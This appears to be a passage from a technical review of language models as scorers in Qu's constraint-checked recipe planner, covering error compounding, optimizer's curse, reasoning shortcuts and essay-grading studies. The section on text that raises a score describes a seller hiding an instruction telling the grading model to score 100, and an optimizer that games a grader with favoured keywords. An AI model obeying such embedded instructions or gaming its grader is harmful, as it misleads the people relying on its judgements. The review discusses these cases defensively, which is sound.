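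They tested the quality of the answers separately on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two factual benchmarks, with half of the pairs correct. Compared with a single true-or-false question, the two questions raised macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights the "true" and "false" classes equally, by about 6 points on average. But they produced a verdict on only about 54% of the pairs, while the single question always produced one. The comparison favours the two-question method because its score leaves out pairs on which the model's answers conflicted or gave no verdict, and these were probably harder than average. The method also took more than twice as long. The models were from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation, and newer ones would probably reach a verdict more often.

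Allen and colleagues also built a medication knowledge base of 228 statements, including some deliberately false rules, such as "benzodiazepines are not addictive". Ordinary inference produced 712 more statements, and GPT-4o checked each one. The system found 92 contradictions. Of these, 25 concerned opioids that the rules classed as non-addictive, and 11 concerned beta-blockers that the rules classed as safe for people with asthma. The other conclusions remained usable.

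This is good evidence that a model can expose false rules and facts in a knowledge base, at least where the errors are gross and the subject is well documented. But the method detects only disagreements between the model and the knowledge base, so it misses any error they share. Allen and colleagues accept that a definite but wrong answer does as much damage as a wrong fact in any other knowledge base.

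### A missing nut tag

Suppose the food database has no nut tag for almond butter, so the checker lets the ingredient through. With a suitability score of 0.8 and α at 0.75, the planner returns a cake that could seriously harm the guest. The guarantee still holds, because the written rule forbids ingredients tagged "nut" and this recipe has none.

The same thing can happen when the database is complete. Qu's system also uses the database to match ingredient names to standard entries. If it matched "frangipane", an almond filling, to the entry for custard, the checker would look up tags that are correct for custard but not for frangipane.

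Better scoring doesn't help here. Almond butter would score high however many times the model was queried, because it is a reasonable substitute for butter. Raising α above 0.8 would exclude it, but not because it contains nuts, so a nut product that baked better would still pass.

It is more useful to reverse the rule and require an explicit "nut-free" tag on every ingredient. A missing tag then makes the planner refuse a safe ingredient (a false reject) instead of passing a dangerous one (a false accept). The planner would still pass an ingredient that someone has wrongly marked "nut-free". A second source might catch that error, such as the label on the jar or a model's answers to Allen and colleagues' two questions about the statement "almond butter contains no nuts". Current models would easily refute that statement, but they might be no more reliable than the database on an obscure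 branded spread.

The planner also needs a policy for when sources disagree. With a paraconsistent logic, it can keep both claims and continue reasoning, which is useful for finding errors in a large knowledge base. If the sources disagree about an allergy, the checker should reject the ingredient until someone has resolved the disagreement.

### An allergy inside the suitability score

The dietary constraints in Qu's suitability prompt become dangerous if a designer sees almond butter score low in testing and decides the separate allergy rule is unnecessary, or if a missing tag leaves the score as the only protection.

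A low score is much weaker than a veto. Suppose the model lowers almond butter's score from 0.8 to 0.5 because of the allergy. A one-step plan then fails at an α of 0.75, but a longer plan with the same ingredient could pass if the planner lowers α for length. A host who lowers α to allow a denser cake also relaxes the allergy requirement, probably without realising it.

The prompt also doesn't guarantee how much the allergy will count. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves using a model's grades, describes a scoring rubric's text as advice that the model may weight, dilute or ignore.

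The score alone doesn't show whether the allergy affected it, so a designer has to score the same ingredients with and without the allergy in the prompt and compare the results. The fix is to remove dietary matters from the suitability prompt and enforce them by rule.

This does remove an accidental safeguard, since a model told about the allergy might have scored an untagged almond butter low enough to exclude it. A separate yes-or-no question about nuts would be a better safeguard, with any product excluded if the answer is "yes" or "unsure".

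### A requirement nobody wrote down

Suppose another guest avoids dairy, and the margarine contains whey. The database correctly tags it as dairy, the state record is accurate, and 0.9 is a fair score for how well the margarine bakes. The planner still returns an unsuitable cake, because no rule refers to the dairy tag.

The guarantee covers a list of constraints, and a shorter list is easier to satisfy. Every plan would satisfy an empty list. A fall in the reported number of violations could therefore mean that the planner has improved or that someone has deleted a rule. More accurate scores or tags would not help distinguish the two.

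The most direct safeguard is to have someone who knows the guests read the rules before planning starts, which is practical when there are only a few rules. A model could also suggest requirements that seem to be missing, for the host to confirm or reject. Neither safeguard helps with a diet that a guest hasn't mentioned and nobody asks about.

A model could also review the finished recipe with an open question, such as whether anything in it might be a problem for these guests. This gives some control back to the model, but the risk is small if the review can only reject recipes. A bad review might then discard a good recipe, but it couldn't approve one that the rules forbid.

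In drug discovery, where the rules are incomplete, Kong and colleagues argue that what they call partial certification is better than none. A program can enforce the known limits on how many bonds each atom forms, while a neural network estimates toxicity. Their argument is reasonable as long as users know which part is certified. A molecule can satisfy every bonding rule and still be poisonous, so in this example the rules don't cover the property that matters most to a patient.

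### Text that raises a score

Suppose a jar of apple sauce is labelled "the perfect butter replacement, trusted by pastry chefs", and the planner copies the label into the scoring prompt. If this raises the score from 0.7 to 0.8, the apple sauce passes an α of 0.75, although the label doesn't change how it bakes. Taking the median doesn't help, because all five queries contain the same label. A seller could also hide an instruction in the product description telling the model to give a score of 100.

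A grading model can be manipulated without anyone intending it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic optimizer that rewrote text to get better grades from a model. The optimizer found keywords that raised the grade, although nothing in its earlier attempts had pointed to them. Imitating the favoured wording was easier than making the text more precise. The developers then spent six rounds refining the grading model's prompt, and report that this failed. The same pressure exists in a planner if another model writes the candidate plans and gets feedback on which ones pass.

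Separating scores from rules is valuable here. Even a persuasive label on a jar of almond butter can't change the database entry, so the nut rule still applies. That protection disappears if a model fills in the nut tag by reading the same label.

For the vague predicates, a designer can give the scorer only structured facts, such as fat and water content, and leave out promotional text. It also helps to score a product again with its description reworded or removed, and to flag large changes in the score for a person to review. Raising α is a poor defence because it also excludes honestly described products, and stronger wording may raise the score further.

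### Small errors in the same direction

Severity is a scorer's consistent tendency to score lower or higher than a reference. Models differ in severity, and a difference that hardly matters for one step can change the outcome for a long plan. Suppose a plan has six steps that each deserve 0.95, and a more severe model gives each of them 0.90.

| Combination rule | Six steps at 0.95 | Six steps at 0.90 |
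|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Under the Łukasiewicz rule, the error in the plan score is the error per step multiplied by the number of steps, unless a score reaches 0 or 1. Here, an error of 0.05 on each of six steps gives an error of 0.30. The product rule gives a somewhat smaller error, and under the minimum rule the error stays at 0.05 regardless of the plan's length.

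With α at 0.7, the severe model's scores would make the planner reject a plan that should just pass under the Łukasiewicz rule. A lenient model causes a more serious mistake. If the correct value for each of six steps is 0.90 and the model gives 0.95, the planner accepts the plan with a score of 0.70 when the correct score is 0.40. Errors in true-or-false answers can compound in a similar way, as Merler and colleagues found with their ViPlan benchmark.

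Random errors do less damage than shared ones under the Łukasiewicz rule because they partly cancel when the scores are added. If the errors in the six scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.05, the plan score has a standard deviation of about 0.12, compared with a shift of 0.30 from a shared error of 0.05. Errors don't cancel this way under the minimum rule, which uses only the lowest score. For six equally good steps, random errors of this size would make the plan score about 0.06 too low on average.

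The median doesn't remove severity, because all five answers share it. Measuring severity requires comparing the model's scores with trusted scores for the same cases. Correcting the step scores is then better than moving α. In the example, lowering α by 0.30 would compensate for the severe model on six-step plans, but would be 0.15 too much on three-step plans.

Qu's optional correction toward observed success rates could also remove a shared error, if there are enough observed results. A home cook won't have many, but a commercial kitchen might. Merging steps reduces how often the error counts, but has the disadvantages described earlier.

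### Choosing the highest score

A planner that picks the highest-scoring option tends to pick one the model overrated, even if the model's scores are right on average. Suppose three substitutes should all score 0.70, and the model's scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the three scores will average about 0.78 and will exceed an α of 0.75 about two times in three. With 16 equally good substitutes, the highest score averages about 0.88 and almost always exceeds α.

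This effect, called the optimizer's curse, is strongest when the options are similar, because luck then has more influence on which one is chosen. If the options differ widely, the best one usually wins. In a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some faulty simulation results but confirmed that the average disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

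A fixed threshold has a similar effect even if there is only one candidate. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes the overvaluation that results from choosing something because its estimate exceeds a threshold. Suppose a substitute should score 0.65, the errors are as before, and α is 0.75. The substitute passes about 16% of the time, and its average score when it passes is about 0.80. The same effect applies to Qu's planner, which accepts plans on the basis of α. The more plans the search tries, the more chances it has to accept an overrated one.

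Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small test. When the systems reused the same 16 items for selection, the final test score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 separate items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

A planner can't get the same improvement by asking a model about apple sauce 256 times. Each extra test item in Hu and Tang's study added new evidence, while repeated queries mostly return the same judgement.

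It helps to score the winner using evidence that played no part in the choice. Hu and Tang found that scoring the original and final instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. For a cake, the planner could choose with one model, then have a different model or an experienced baker score the winner. A second model would catch mistakes that only the first makes, but not mistakes they share.

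Another option is to correct the scores statistically. If the true suitability of the candidates varies about as much as the scoring errors do, the best estimate for a candidate is halfway between its score and the group average. A substitute that scores 0.9 in a group averaging 0.6 would get 0.75. This makes the accepted score more realistic, but applying the same correction to every candidate leaves their order unchanged. It may also do little for results, since Hu and Tang tried an acceptance rule based on this kind of correction and found that over whole runs it did no better than keeping whatever scored best.

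The scorer may also be unable to tell the candidates apart. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four candidates whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the model gives all four the same top score, picking one at random yields an average quality of only about 0.74. The model's scores may still agree well with true quality across a large dataset, because it handles the easy comparisons correctly. Validating a scorer that has to choose between similar substitutes therefore requires testing whether it picks the best from groups of candidates for the same recipe, as well as measuring overall agreement.

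### Right answers from wrong predicates

Suppose a caterer trains a model to read ingredient lists and evaluate two predicates, "contains nuts" and "contains dairy". The rule rejects a product if either is true, because the guest in the training examples avoids both. The examples record only whether each product was acceptable. A model that labels almond butter as dairy and ordinary butter as nuts would still reject both, so the caterer would see perfect results. If the next guest is allergic only to nuts, and the caterer correctly changes the rule to check only for nuts, the same model will let the almond butter through.

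*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that a system gives accurate answers that comply with its rules but gets the underlying concepts wrong. Its main example is a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. A network that confuses the two still stops whenever it should. If someone then adapts the rules for an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the vehicle drives on when there are pedestrians in the road.

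Reasoning shortcuts arise because the rules give the same answer for different combinations of concepts, so the answer doesn't reveal which combination was present. More data of the same kind can't solve this. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) points out that a network that confuses concepts in this way can classify even an exhaustive training set perfectly. These shortcuts are a particular problem for a design meant to let users change the rules without retraining the model, because changing the rules turns the hidden error into a wrong decision.

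Qu's grounder is less exposed to this risk because it is a general language model that nobody trained on accept-or-reject results for recipes. The risk returns if someone tunes the model or its prompt using only final outcomes. Qu's optional correction, which moves the scores toward the success rate, could cause a related error. If cakes with margarine keep failing because the oven runs hot, the correction would lower margarine's suitability score.

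Checking whether the final decisions are right or comply with the rules can't expose a reasoning shortcut. Marconato and colleagues describe reasoning shortcuts as hard to detect or prevent without labels for the concepts, which are often expensive to collect. For the caterer, using such labels would mean checking the nut and dairy answers separately against products with known ingredients. Running the system with a rule for a guest who avoids only nuts would also reveal the confusion. So would reading the individual predicate values, since most people would notice that the model had listed almond butter as dairy.

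## Measurements of models as scorers

A language model's scores can be good in one respect and bad in another. A score is stable if it barely changes when someone repeats the question, rewords it slightly or moves to a newer version of the model. It is correctly placed if 0.7 from the model means what 0.7 meant to the person who set α. It is close to human usage if the model ranks cases as people do and is unsure where people disagree. Scores that are stable and rank cases correctly can still all be too low, which leads to errors when a planner compares them with a fixed threshold. Such a planner depends on all three properties, but most validation studies report only how well a model's scores agree with human ones.

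### Severity in essay scoring

The most thorough measurements come from essay grading. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models from four providers score 2,377 student essays at least three times each. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. Of the essays, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam that awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The other 1,400 were English essays that two trained people had scored independently.

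On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 30 points above the human reference on average, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 189 points below it. That is a gap of 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays with the same instructions. Yet all 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, between .47 and .56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because subtracting 189 points from every score leaves it unchanged. For example, Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick both had a correlation of .53, although their average scores were 149 points apart.

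On a scale from 0 to 1, 219 points is about 0.22, which is enough to change the margarine from accepted to rejected at an α of 0.75.

Trained people differ far less. The two human raters of each English essay set differed by at most 1% of the score range on average, while the 11 models that scored these essays spanned 15 to 33% of it. The range tends to be wider with 11 raters than with two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the models' was still 8 to 15 times as large. The Portuguese essays have a weaker human reference, with one score per essay from online correction services. This makes each model's distance from a correct score less certain, but doesn't affect the 219-point gap between models.

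The models' severity varied with essay quality. On the Portuguese essays, they averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because some essays with very low human scores were unlucky with their rater, and a second rater would tend to score them higher. To remove the artefact, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the models' scores with the other rater's. The models still compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets, but not on the third, and the pattern reversed on the fourth. A planner whose grounder compresses the scale would lose some of the difference between adequate and excellent substitutes, and adding a constant to every score would not restore it.

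A severity measurement also applies only to the prompt that produced it. Rewording the scoring instructions barely changed the models' ranking from lenient to severe in Portuguese (rank correlation .89) but changed it much more in English (.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted some models' severity by almost 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores.

One planned test did not show that correcting for severity changes which models agree best with people, although it could have detected only large changes. A designer can therefore probably choose a model by its agreement with people and correct its severity afterwards.

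### Changes of model version

Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays. All five shifts were larger than chance would explain.

| Older and newer model | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

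Newer versions were not reliably closer to the human reference. Successive Sonnet versions were 101, 56 and then 189 points below it. A planner whose owner set α with Sonnet 4.5 would have become much stricter after the upgrade.

Sunkavalli predicted that an update could change severity while agreement with human scores stayed the same. This was wrong, since agreement clearly changed in four of the five comparisons. A change in agreement can therefore be a warning, but it doesn't show whether scores went up or down, or by how much.

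All the models ran on one hosting service, where a model's name can later refer to a different version. The measured shifts may therefore reflect changes to the service as well as to the models. Partway through the study, the provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from accounts like the one used, so that model has no English results. To reproduce an old score, an auditor needs a record of the exact model version, which may no longer be available.

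### What five answers can and cannot fix

Repeating the question made the essay scores more stable but did little to improve their accuracy. Nine of the 12 models met the study's standard for repeatability with a single answer, and the other three needed two. Much of the remaining variation came from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting it to zero removed 38% to 100% of the variation, depending on the model, but changed average severity by no more than 9 points.

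Sunkavalli compared the models' error with the disagreement between the two trained people. The best model's error was smaller than that disagreement on one of the four English essay sets and larger on the other three, even after averaging three answers.

In the Portuguese results, repeated answers from one model about one essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Differences in overall severity between models had a standard deviation of about 64 points, and their disagreements about particular essays had one of 59. If the variation between repeated answers is normally distributed, taking the median of five, as Qu does, would reduce the 43 points to about 23 and leave the other two figures unchanged. A score's typical distance from the average of all the models would then fall only from about 98 points to 91.

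Asking five different models once each and averaging their scores would reduce that distance to about 44 points, because some of their differences cancel out. But the average of all 12 models was 88 points below the human reference, and adding more models would not correct that. Qu compared one query with five in the planner, but a higher success rate there would not show that the scores were correctly placed.

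### A study that found more noise

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found much more random variation. For each of 29 questions, two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two answers 50 times and scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of the comparisons differed from the model's majority verdict. Random variation between repeated scores of the same answer made up 44.7% of the total variance in scores.

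Most of the difference comes from how the studies were designed. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers that were hard to separate. Their scores averaged 9.3 and 9.4, so close that a tiny fluctuation reverses the verdict. The noise in individual scores was not so different, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, or about 7% of the scale, for Yagubyan's answers and about 4% for the Portuguese essays. But the essays varied much more in quality than the answers did, so the noise was only about 12% as large as the total variation in their scores. The ENEM score is also the sum of five sub-scores, which lets some noise cancel.

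Temperature also affected how stable the verdicts were. Yagubyan used a temperature of 1.0, compared with 0.7 for the essays. Lowering it to zero cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The instability was concentrated in certain questions. The median question had a minority share of 4 to 6%, while the worst reached 56%. A minority share could exceed half because verdicts could also be ties.

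A little noise in a score can change a planner's decision only when the score is close to α. Suppose a substitute's scores centre on 0.77, α is 0.75, and the noise is as large as in Yagubyan's study. A single query would wrongly reject the substitute about 38% of the time, and the median of five about 29% of the time. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 answers to match the 50-answer verdict 95% of the time, and for the least stable questions even 50 were not enough. When the five answers fall on both sides of α, sending the case to a person is probably better than continuing to ask the model.

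Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change a model's verdict, and repeating the same prompt can't reveal this. In Yagubyan's study, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models after adding typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to their prompts. It measured how much the spread of quality within each rating changed between versions of the prompt, and counted a change of less than 10% as consistent. None of the models met this standard on all 20 criteria. For GPT-4o, for example, the change was 5% for the relevance of a summary but 29% for its coherence.

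Asking the models to reason before answering had mixed effects. When the prompt already included detailed instructions, it improved GPT-4o's figure for the naturalness of a dialogue from 10% to 1% but worsened GPT-4o-mini's from 21% to 47%. Designers therefore have to test the exact combination of model, prompt and predicate they plan to use.

Choi and colleagues also show that models' scores can be stable without being close to human usage. When models rated the quality of generated images with a fixed prompt, at least 80% of the variance in their ratings reflected consistent differences between images. But the correlations with human ratings were close to zero, so the models were apparently measuring something other than what people meant by quality.

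### Anchor cases and a 20-essay monitor

If a trusted person has already scored a set of anchor cases, the average difference between their scores and the model's can be used to correct the model's later scores. Sunkavalli tested this on the Portuguese essays, but the test was exploratory because it was not part of the original plan.

| Number of anchor essays | Typical error on other essays, out of 1,000 |
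|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Most of the benefit came from the first 10 anchors. With 100 anchors, a correction that also stretched or compressed the scale reduced the error to 154, though the data were too uncertain to show that this was an improvement. A more flexible correction overfit the anchors and gave an error of 178. The remaining error comes mostly from disagreements about particular essays, which no general correction can remove.

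The effect on decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The total error rate fell from 57% to 26%, but false accepts rose because the model's severe scoring had kept weak essays below the pass mark. In a planner where a false accept is the worse mistake, it makes sense to correct the scores first and then deliberately choose a higher α. An uncorrected severe model would also reject more than necessary, but nobody would have chosen how much more, and the next update could change the amount.

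Anchors also help after a model update. Without correction, switching from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would make a group of students appear to decline by 133 points. Correcting each version with 100 anchors removed almost all of this false decline on average, though the result of a single correction typically varied by about 7 points.

For monitoring, the old and new versions score the same 20 essays, and a statistical test compares each essay's two scores. This detected four of the five version shifts at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in 4 to 6% of trials. The smallest shift, of 19 points, required about 100 essays. The monitor needs no new human scores because it compares the model's new scores with its old ones. It doesn't show which version is closer to the truth, so after an alarm someone has to check the versions against the anchors. Long plans may need the 100-essay monitor, since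 small shifts in each step add up.

A third remedy, scoring each competency in a separate call, addresses the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences scores that should be independent. It roughly halved the effect across six cheaper models. It is unclear whether models are more prone to the effect than trained people, because two comparisons in the same study gave opposite results. A planner that needs scores for both "good flavour" and "stable enough" should still request them separately, since this adds only one call.

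### The choice of rating scale

Qu's prompt asks for a rating from 0 to 100. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the range matters. Twelve graduate students and six models rated the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks, including tests of sentence similarity, toxic language and summary quality. Everyone could use fractions, so any effect came from the range and not from the number of available values. The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient that reaches 1 only when scores are equal, so unlike a correlation, it falls when one group scores more harshly than the other.

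| Scale | Agreement between people and models |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | .853 |
| 0–10 | .805 |
| 0–100 | .840 |

The scale affected agreement much less than the task did. On the 0–5 scale, agreement ranged from .905 for sentence similarity to .517 for open-ended answers. Agreement was highest on the 0–100 scale for sentence similarity and on the 0–10 scale for open-ended answers. Changing Qu's prompt to a 0–5 scale would therefore probably gain little, and any benefit for substitutes would need to be tested.

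It would also mean choosing α again, because a model's rescaled scores don't always match across scales. The average agreement of a model with itself across scales was around .95 for sentence similarity and toxicity, but only .74 for open-ended answers. "Suitable substitute" is probably more like the open-ended answers, so 0.75 on one scale may not correspond to 3.75 out of 5.

A scale with too few steps can also make scores less reliable. When Choi and colleagues replaced a 3-point scale with a 5-point one for three qualities of dialogue, the share of variance in the scores that reflected consistent differences in quality rose above 90% in nearly every case. A 7-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

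### Ten words, five amounts

People can also put a vague word into an instruction and leave the model to choose a number. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) studied this with 6,620 runs on one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had to divide working time among three tasks, and the instruction asked for more time on innovation, using one of ten words from "slightly" to "drastically".

When the instruction gave no starting share, the ten words produced only five different median results at temperature zero. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, while "drastically" and "dramatically" gave 70%. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly", perhaps because the model treated it as a call for restraint. Raising the temperature made the answers vary more but did not separate the four weakest words.

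In other runs, the instruction stated the current share, from 0 to 89%. This starting share accounted for about ten times as much of the variation in the final share as the word did. Because the final share includes the starting share, a model that always added 5 points for "slightly" and 20 for "drastically" would produce a similar imbalance. The size of the increase is more informative. From a start of 0 or 5%, the stronger words gave a median share about 40 points higher than the weaker ones. From 50% the gap was 5 points, and from 75% all ten words led to 80%.

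The model's behaviour changed abruptly near the limit. Starting from 89%, it still made small increases in response to the weaker words, but it declined to act in all 30 runs with "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly". It declined 29 times with "dramatically" but acted 28 times with "drastically", usually raising the share to about 91%.

Tabach had no human baseline, so the results don't show that the model misunderstood the words. People might also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as the same amount, and would surely make smaller increases when less room was left. Tabach also had no version of the instruction without an intensity word, so 50% may be the model's response to any request for more.

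In scoring, the model starts with a case and judges how well a word fits it, while the experiment runs in the opposite direction. Its results are still a reason to control strictness through α rather than wording. A host who changes "suitable" to "very suitable" in the prompt can't be sure the scores will fall, or by how much. The results apply more directly when a planner lets the model turn "a little less milk" into millilitres.

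### Comparisons with people

The most encouraging comparison of models with people uses the party game Wavelength, in which one player gives a clue to a hidden position between two opposites and another guesses the position. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) compares models' guesses with people's on 100 such clues, with 40 human guesses for each. On a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), for example, people placed "early winter" at 76 on average. The guesses of the best model in each family typically had a correlation above .9 with the human averages, while smaller models did worse.

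Scores for butter substitutes are unlikely to match people's judgments this well. The researchers kept only the clue that people had understood best for each position, and the positions covered the whole scale. Ranking several decent substitutes that should all score between 0.65 and 0.90 is harder.

The models' guesses also clustered around one value, while people's guesses covered a fairly wide range. Five nearly identical answers from a model are therefore poor evidence that people would agree about the case.

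*VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025) found that models did much worse with words for quantities. In the study, 203 people used a slider to rate how accurately statements such as "There are many horses in the image" described photographs, giving 20,300 ratings. The researchers then measured the probability that each of five vision-language models assigned to the same statements. For the two best models, the correlations with the human ratings ranged from .21 for "some" to .54 for "a lot of".

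When Wong and colleagues asked models directly for a score from 0 to 100, most answers were at or near the ends of the scale. The two best models also accepted "some" however many objects there were. These were fairly small models from 2023 and 2024, and the larger models in the Wavelength study clearly used the middle of the scale. But a designer should check how a grounder's scores are distributed before setting α. If almost all of them are near 0 or 1, they are in effect yes-or-no answers, and moving α from 0.6 to 0.8 will change very little.

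*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a satellite navigation device counts as a car "accessory". It phrased each dispute in nine ways and compared the results with answers from 1,338 people. Some phrasings reversed the order of "yes" and "no", and others asked whether the person was not covered. These changes could reverse a model's conclusion, and the models' judgements were at best moderately correlated with the human ones. The models were GPT-4 and 14 with downloadable weights, so current models would probably do better. A designer can easily reuse the method by asking whether the apple sauce is suitable and, separately, whether it is unsuitable, then checking that the two scores are consistent.

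People differ in what they mean by probability words. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines earlier studies into a reference table of these words. One of those studies gives an average of 72% for "likely", while in another the middle half of answers ran from 55 to 85%. A model that puts "likely" at 60% is below the average, but many people would use the word the same way. Earlier work discussed in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found a more worrying reason for models to differ from people. Models read such words much as people do, but a model's own beliefs about a statement distort the number it gives. A grounder's general opinion of a product might similarly affect its score on a narrower question, such as how the product bakes.

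For a borderline case, the spread of human opinion may be more useful than the average. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that forcing a model to settle such cases lets it make a value judgement that then appears to follow from the written criteria. A graded score only delays this decision, because comparing the score with α still produces a yes or no. If several bakers score the anchors, the record can show where they disagreed, and the host can decide those cases in person.

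### From essays to "stable enough"

The essay results are good evidence that models can differ greatly in severity and that an update can change a model's severity. Judgments of "stable enough" or "suitable substitute" probably have the same problems, since nothing about these problems seems specific to essays. The figures don't carry over, because severity in Sunkavalli's data changed with the essay collection and the form of the scoring instructions. A gap of 219 points in 1,000 on essays therefore does not predict a gap of 0.22 between two models judging cake layers.

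The differences could be smaller or larger for the cake than for essays. A stack of three cake layers has far fewer things to weigh than an essay, which should reduce disagreement. But the exam has official criteria for each of its five competencies, while "stable enough" leaves open what the cake has to withstand. A stack that is stable enough for a photograph may not survive a car journey. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point about "many" and "few", whose thresholds depend on context and expectations. Describing the journey in the prompt would probably improve the scoring more than repeating the query any number of times.

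The essay models also had to answer within 100 tokens (roughly 75 words), which left no room to reason first. Reasoning might reduce severity or merely change it. Several newer generations of models have appeared since.

Stability is easier to test than essay quality. A baker can stack the layers, drive around the block and see whether they slide, so the anchors can be test outcomes as well as opinions. Suitability is only partly testable, because a baker can measure how far a cake rises but has to judge how it tastes. The essay study suggests that 10 to 30 anchor cases would give most of the available improvement. A kitchen could collect that many in a few weeks, but it would need enough cases near α to show which side of it the model puts them on.

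## Controlled experiments in planning

Good scores on essays don't guarantee good plans. An experiment can show whether separating a model's judgements from the rules improves planning only if it runs the same model with and without the separation. Few published tests do this, and most of them also use predicates that are either true or false. Qu's planner, which uses graded scores, is the exception.

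### Recipes with missing ingredients

In Qu's recipe test, the system has to replace missing ingredients in recipes from RecipeNLG, a public collection. A result fails if it breaks any constraint, for instance by including a forbidden allergen, requiring equipment the cook lacks or exceeding the time limit. Three other methods were tested on the same tasks, by default with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

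| Method | How it works | Success | Overlap with reference text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu's planner | combines graded scores, rules and search | 83.6% | 90.5 |
| Retrieval | looks up a substitute in a database and edits the recipe from a template | 67.8% | 92.7 |
| Tool-using model | alternates between reasoning and calling tools | 52.1% | 90.8 |
| Direct prompting | writes the whole recipe at once | 20.4% | 90.4 |

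The last column shows BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a text shares with a reference. Scores barely differ between the methods, because most of a recipe stays the same when one ingredient changes. Direct prompting had almost the same BLEU score as Qu's planner but failed on four recipes out of five.

Neither column measures whether the substitutes were suitable, which is the vague condition the graded scores are meant to assess. An unappetizing nut-free cake counts as a success if it stays within the written limits. The test gives good evidence that the planner respects hard constraints, but no direct evidence that its scores improve the cooking.

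The success rate also favours any system that checks its own output, as Qu's planner does. The retrieval method considers constraints when it looks up a substitute, but Qu does not say that any of the three alternatives runs its finished recipe through the same checker and tries again after a failure.

That missing comparison could considerably change how these results should be interpreted. If every recipe were equally hard and every attempt independent, direct prompting with a 20.4% success rate would produce at least one valid recipe in eight attempts 84% of the time. The tool-using model would reach 89% in three attempts. Real attempts would do worse because failures tend to cluster on the hard recipes. But eight attempts would not obviously require more computation than Qu's planner, which queries the model five times for every score. Without this comparison, nobody can tell how much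 of the 63-point lead over direct prompting comes from the checker and how much from the graded scores and the search.

The planner's lead is probably smaller with current models, because a newer model prompted directly would probably break far fewer constraints than GPT-4o did. Qu ran the planner with several other models and got success rates of roughly 80 to 92%, with the best result from Claude 3.5, but didn't report results for the other methods with those models. The paper also doesn't give the number of recipes or a margin of error.

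### Formal planning problems

The second test used public problems in PDDL3, a version of the planning language PDDL that adds preferences. A preference is a condition that a plan should meet if possible, with a penalty if it doesn't. Qu's planner solved 85.2% of these problems. SGPlan, a classical planner that uses no language model, solved 90.6%, and two other classical planners solved 25.1% and 21.3%.

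Here too, success means only that the plan is valid, regardless of how many preferences it met, although preferences are the reason for choosing these problems. Preferences also differ from vague predicates. A preference such as "the parcel arrives before noon" is either met or not, and it is soft only because a plan may leave it unmet. Qu acknowledges this difference and treats the problems as a conservative stand-in. The result suggests that the planner handles ordinary formal planning fairly well, although a specialised program still did better.

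### Removing parts of the planner

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to measure its contribution. Qu reports three.

| Version | Formal problems | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 85.2% | 83.6% |
| One query per score instead of five | 74.5% | 78.5% |
| No merging of steps | 48.3% | 51.0% |
| Minimum rule instead of Łukasiewicz | 69.7% | 72.8% |

None of these versions removes the checker, so the ablations don't measure the value of the separation either.

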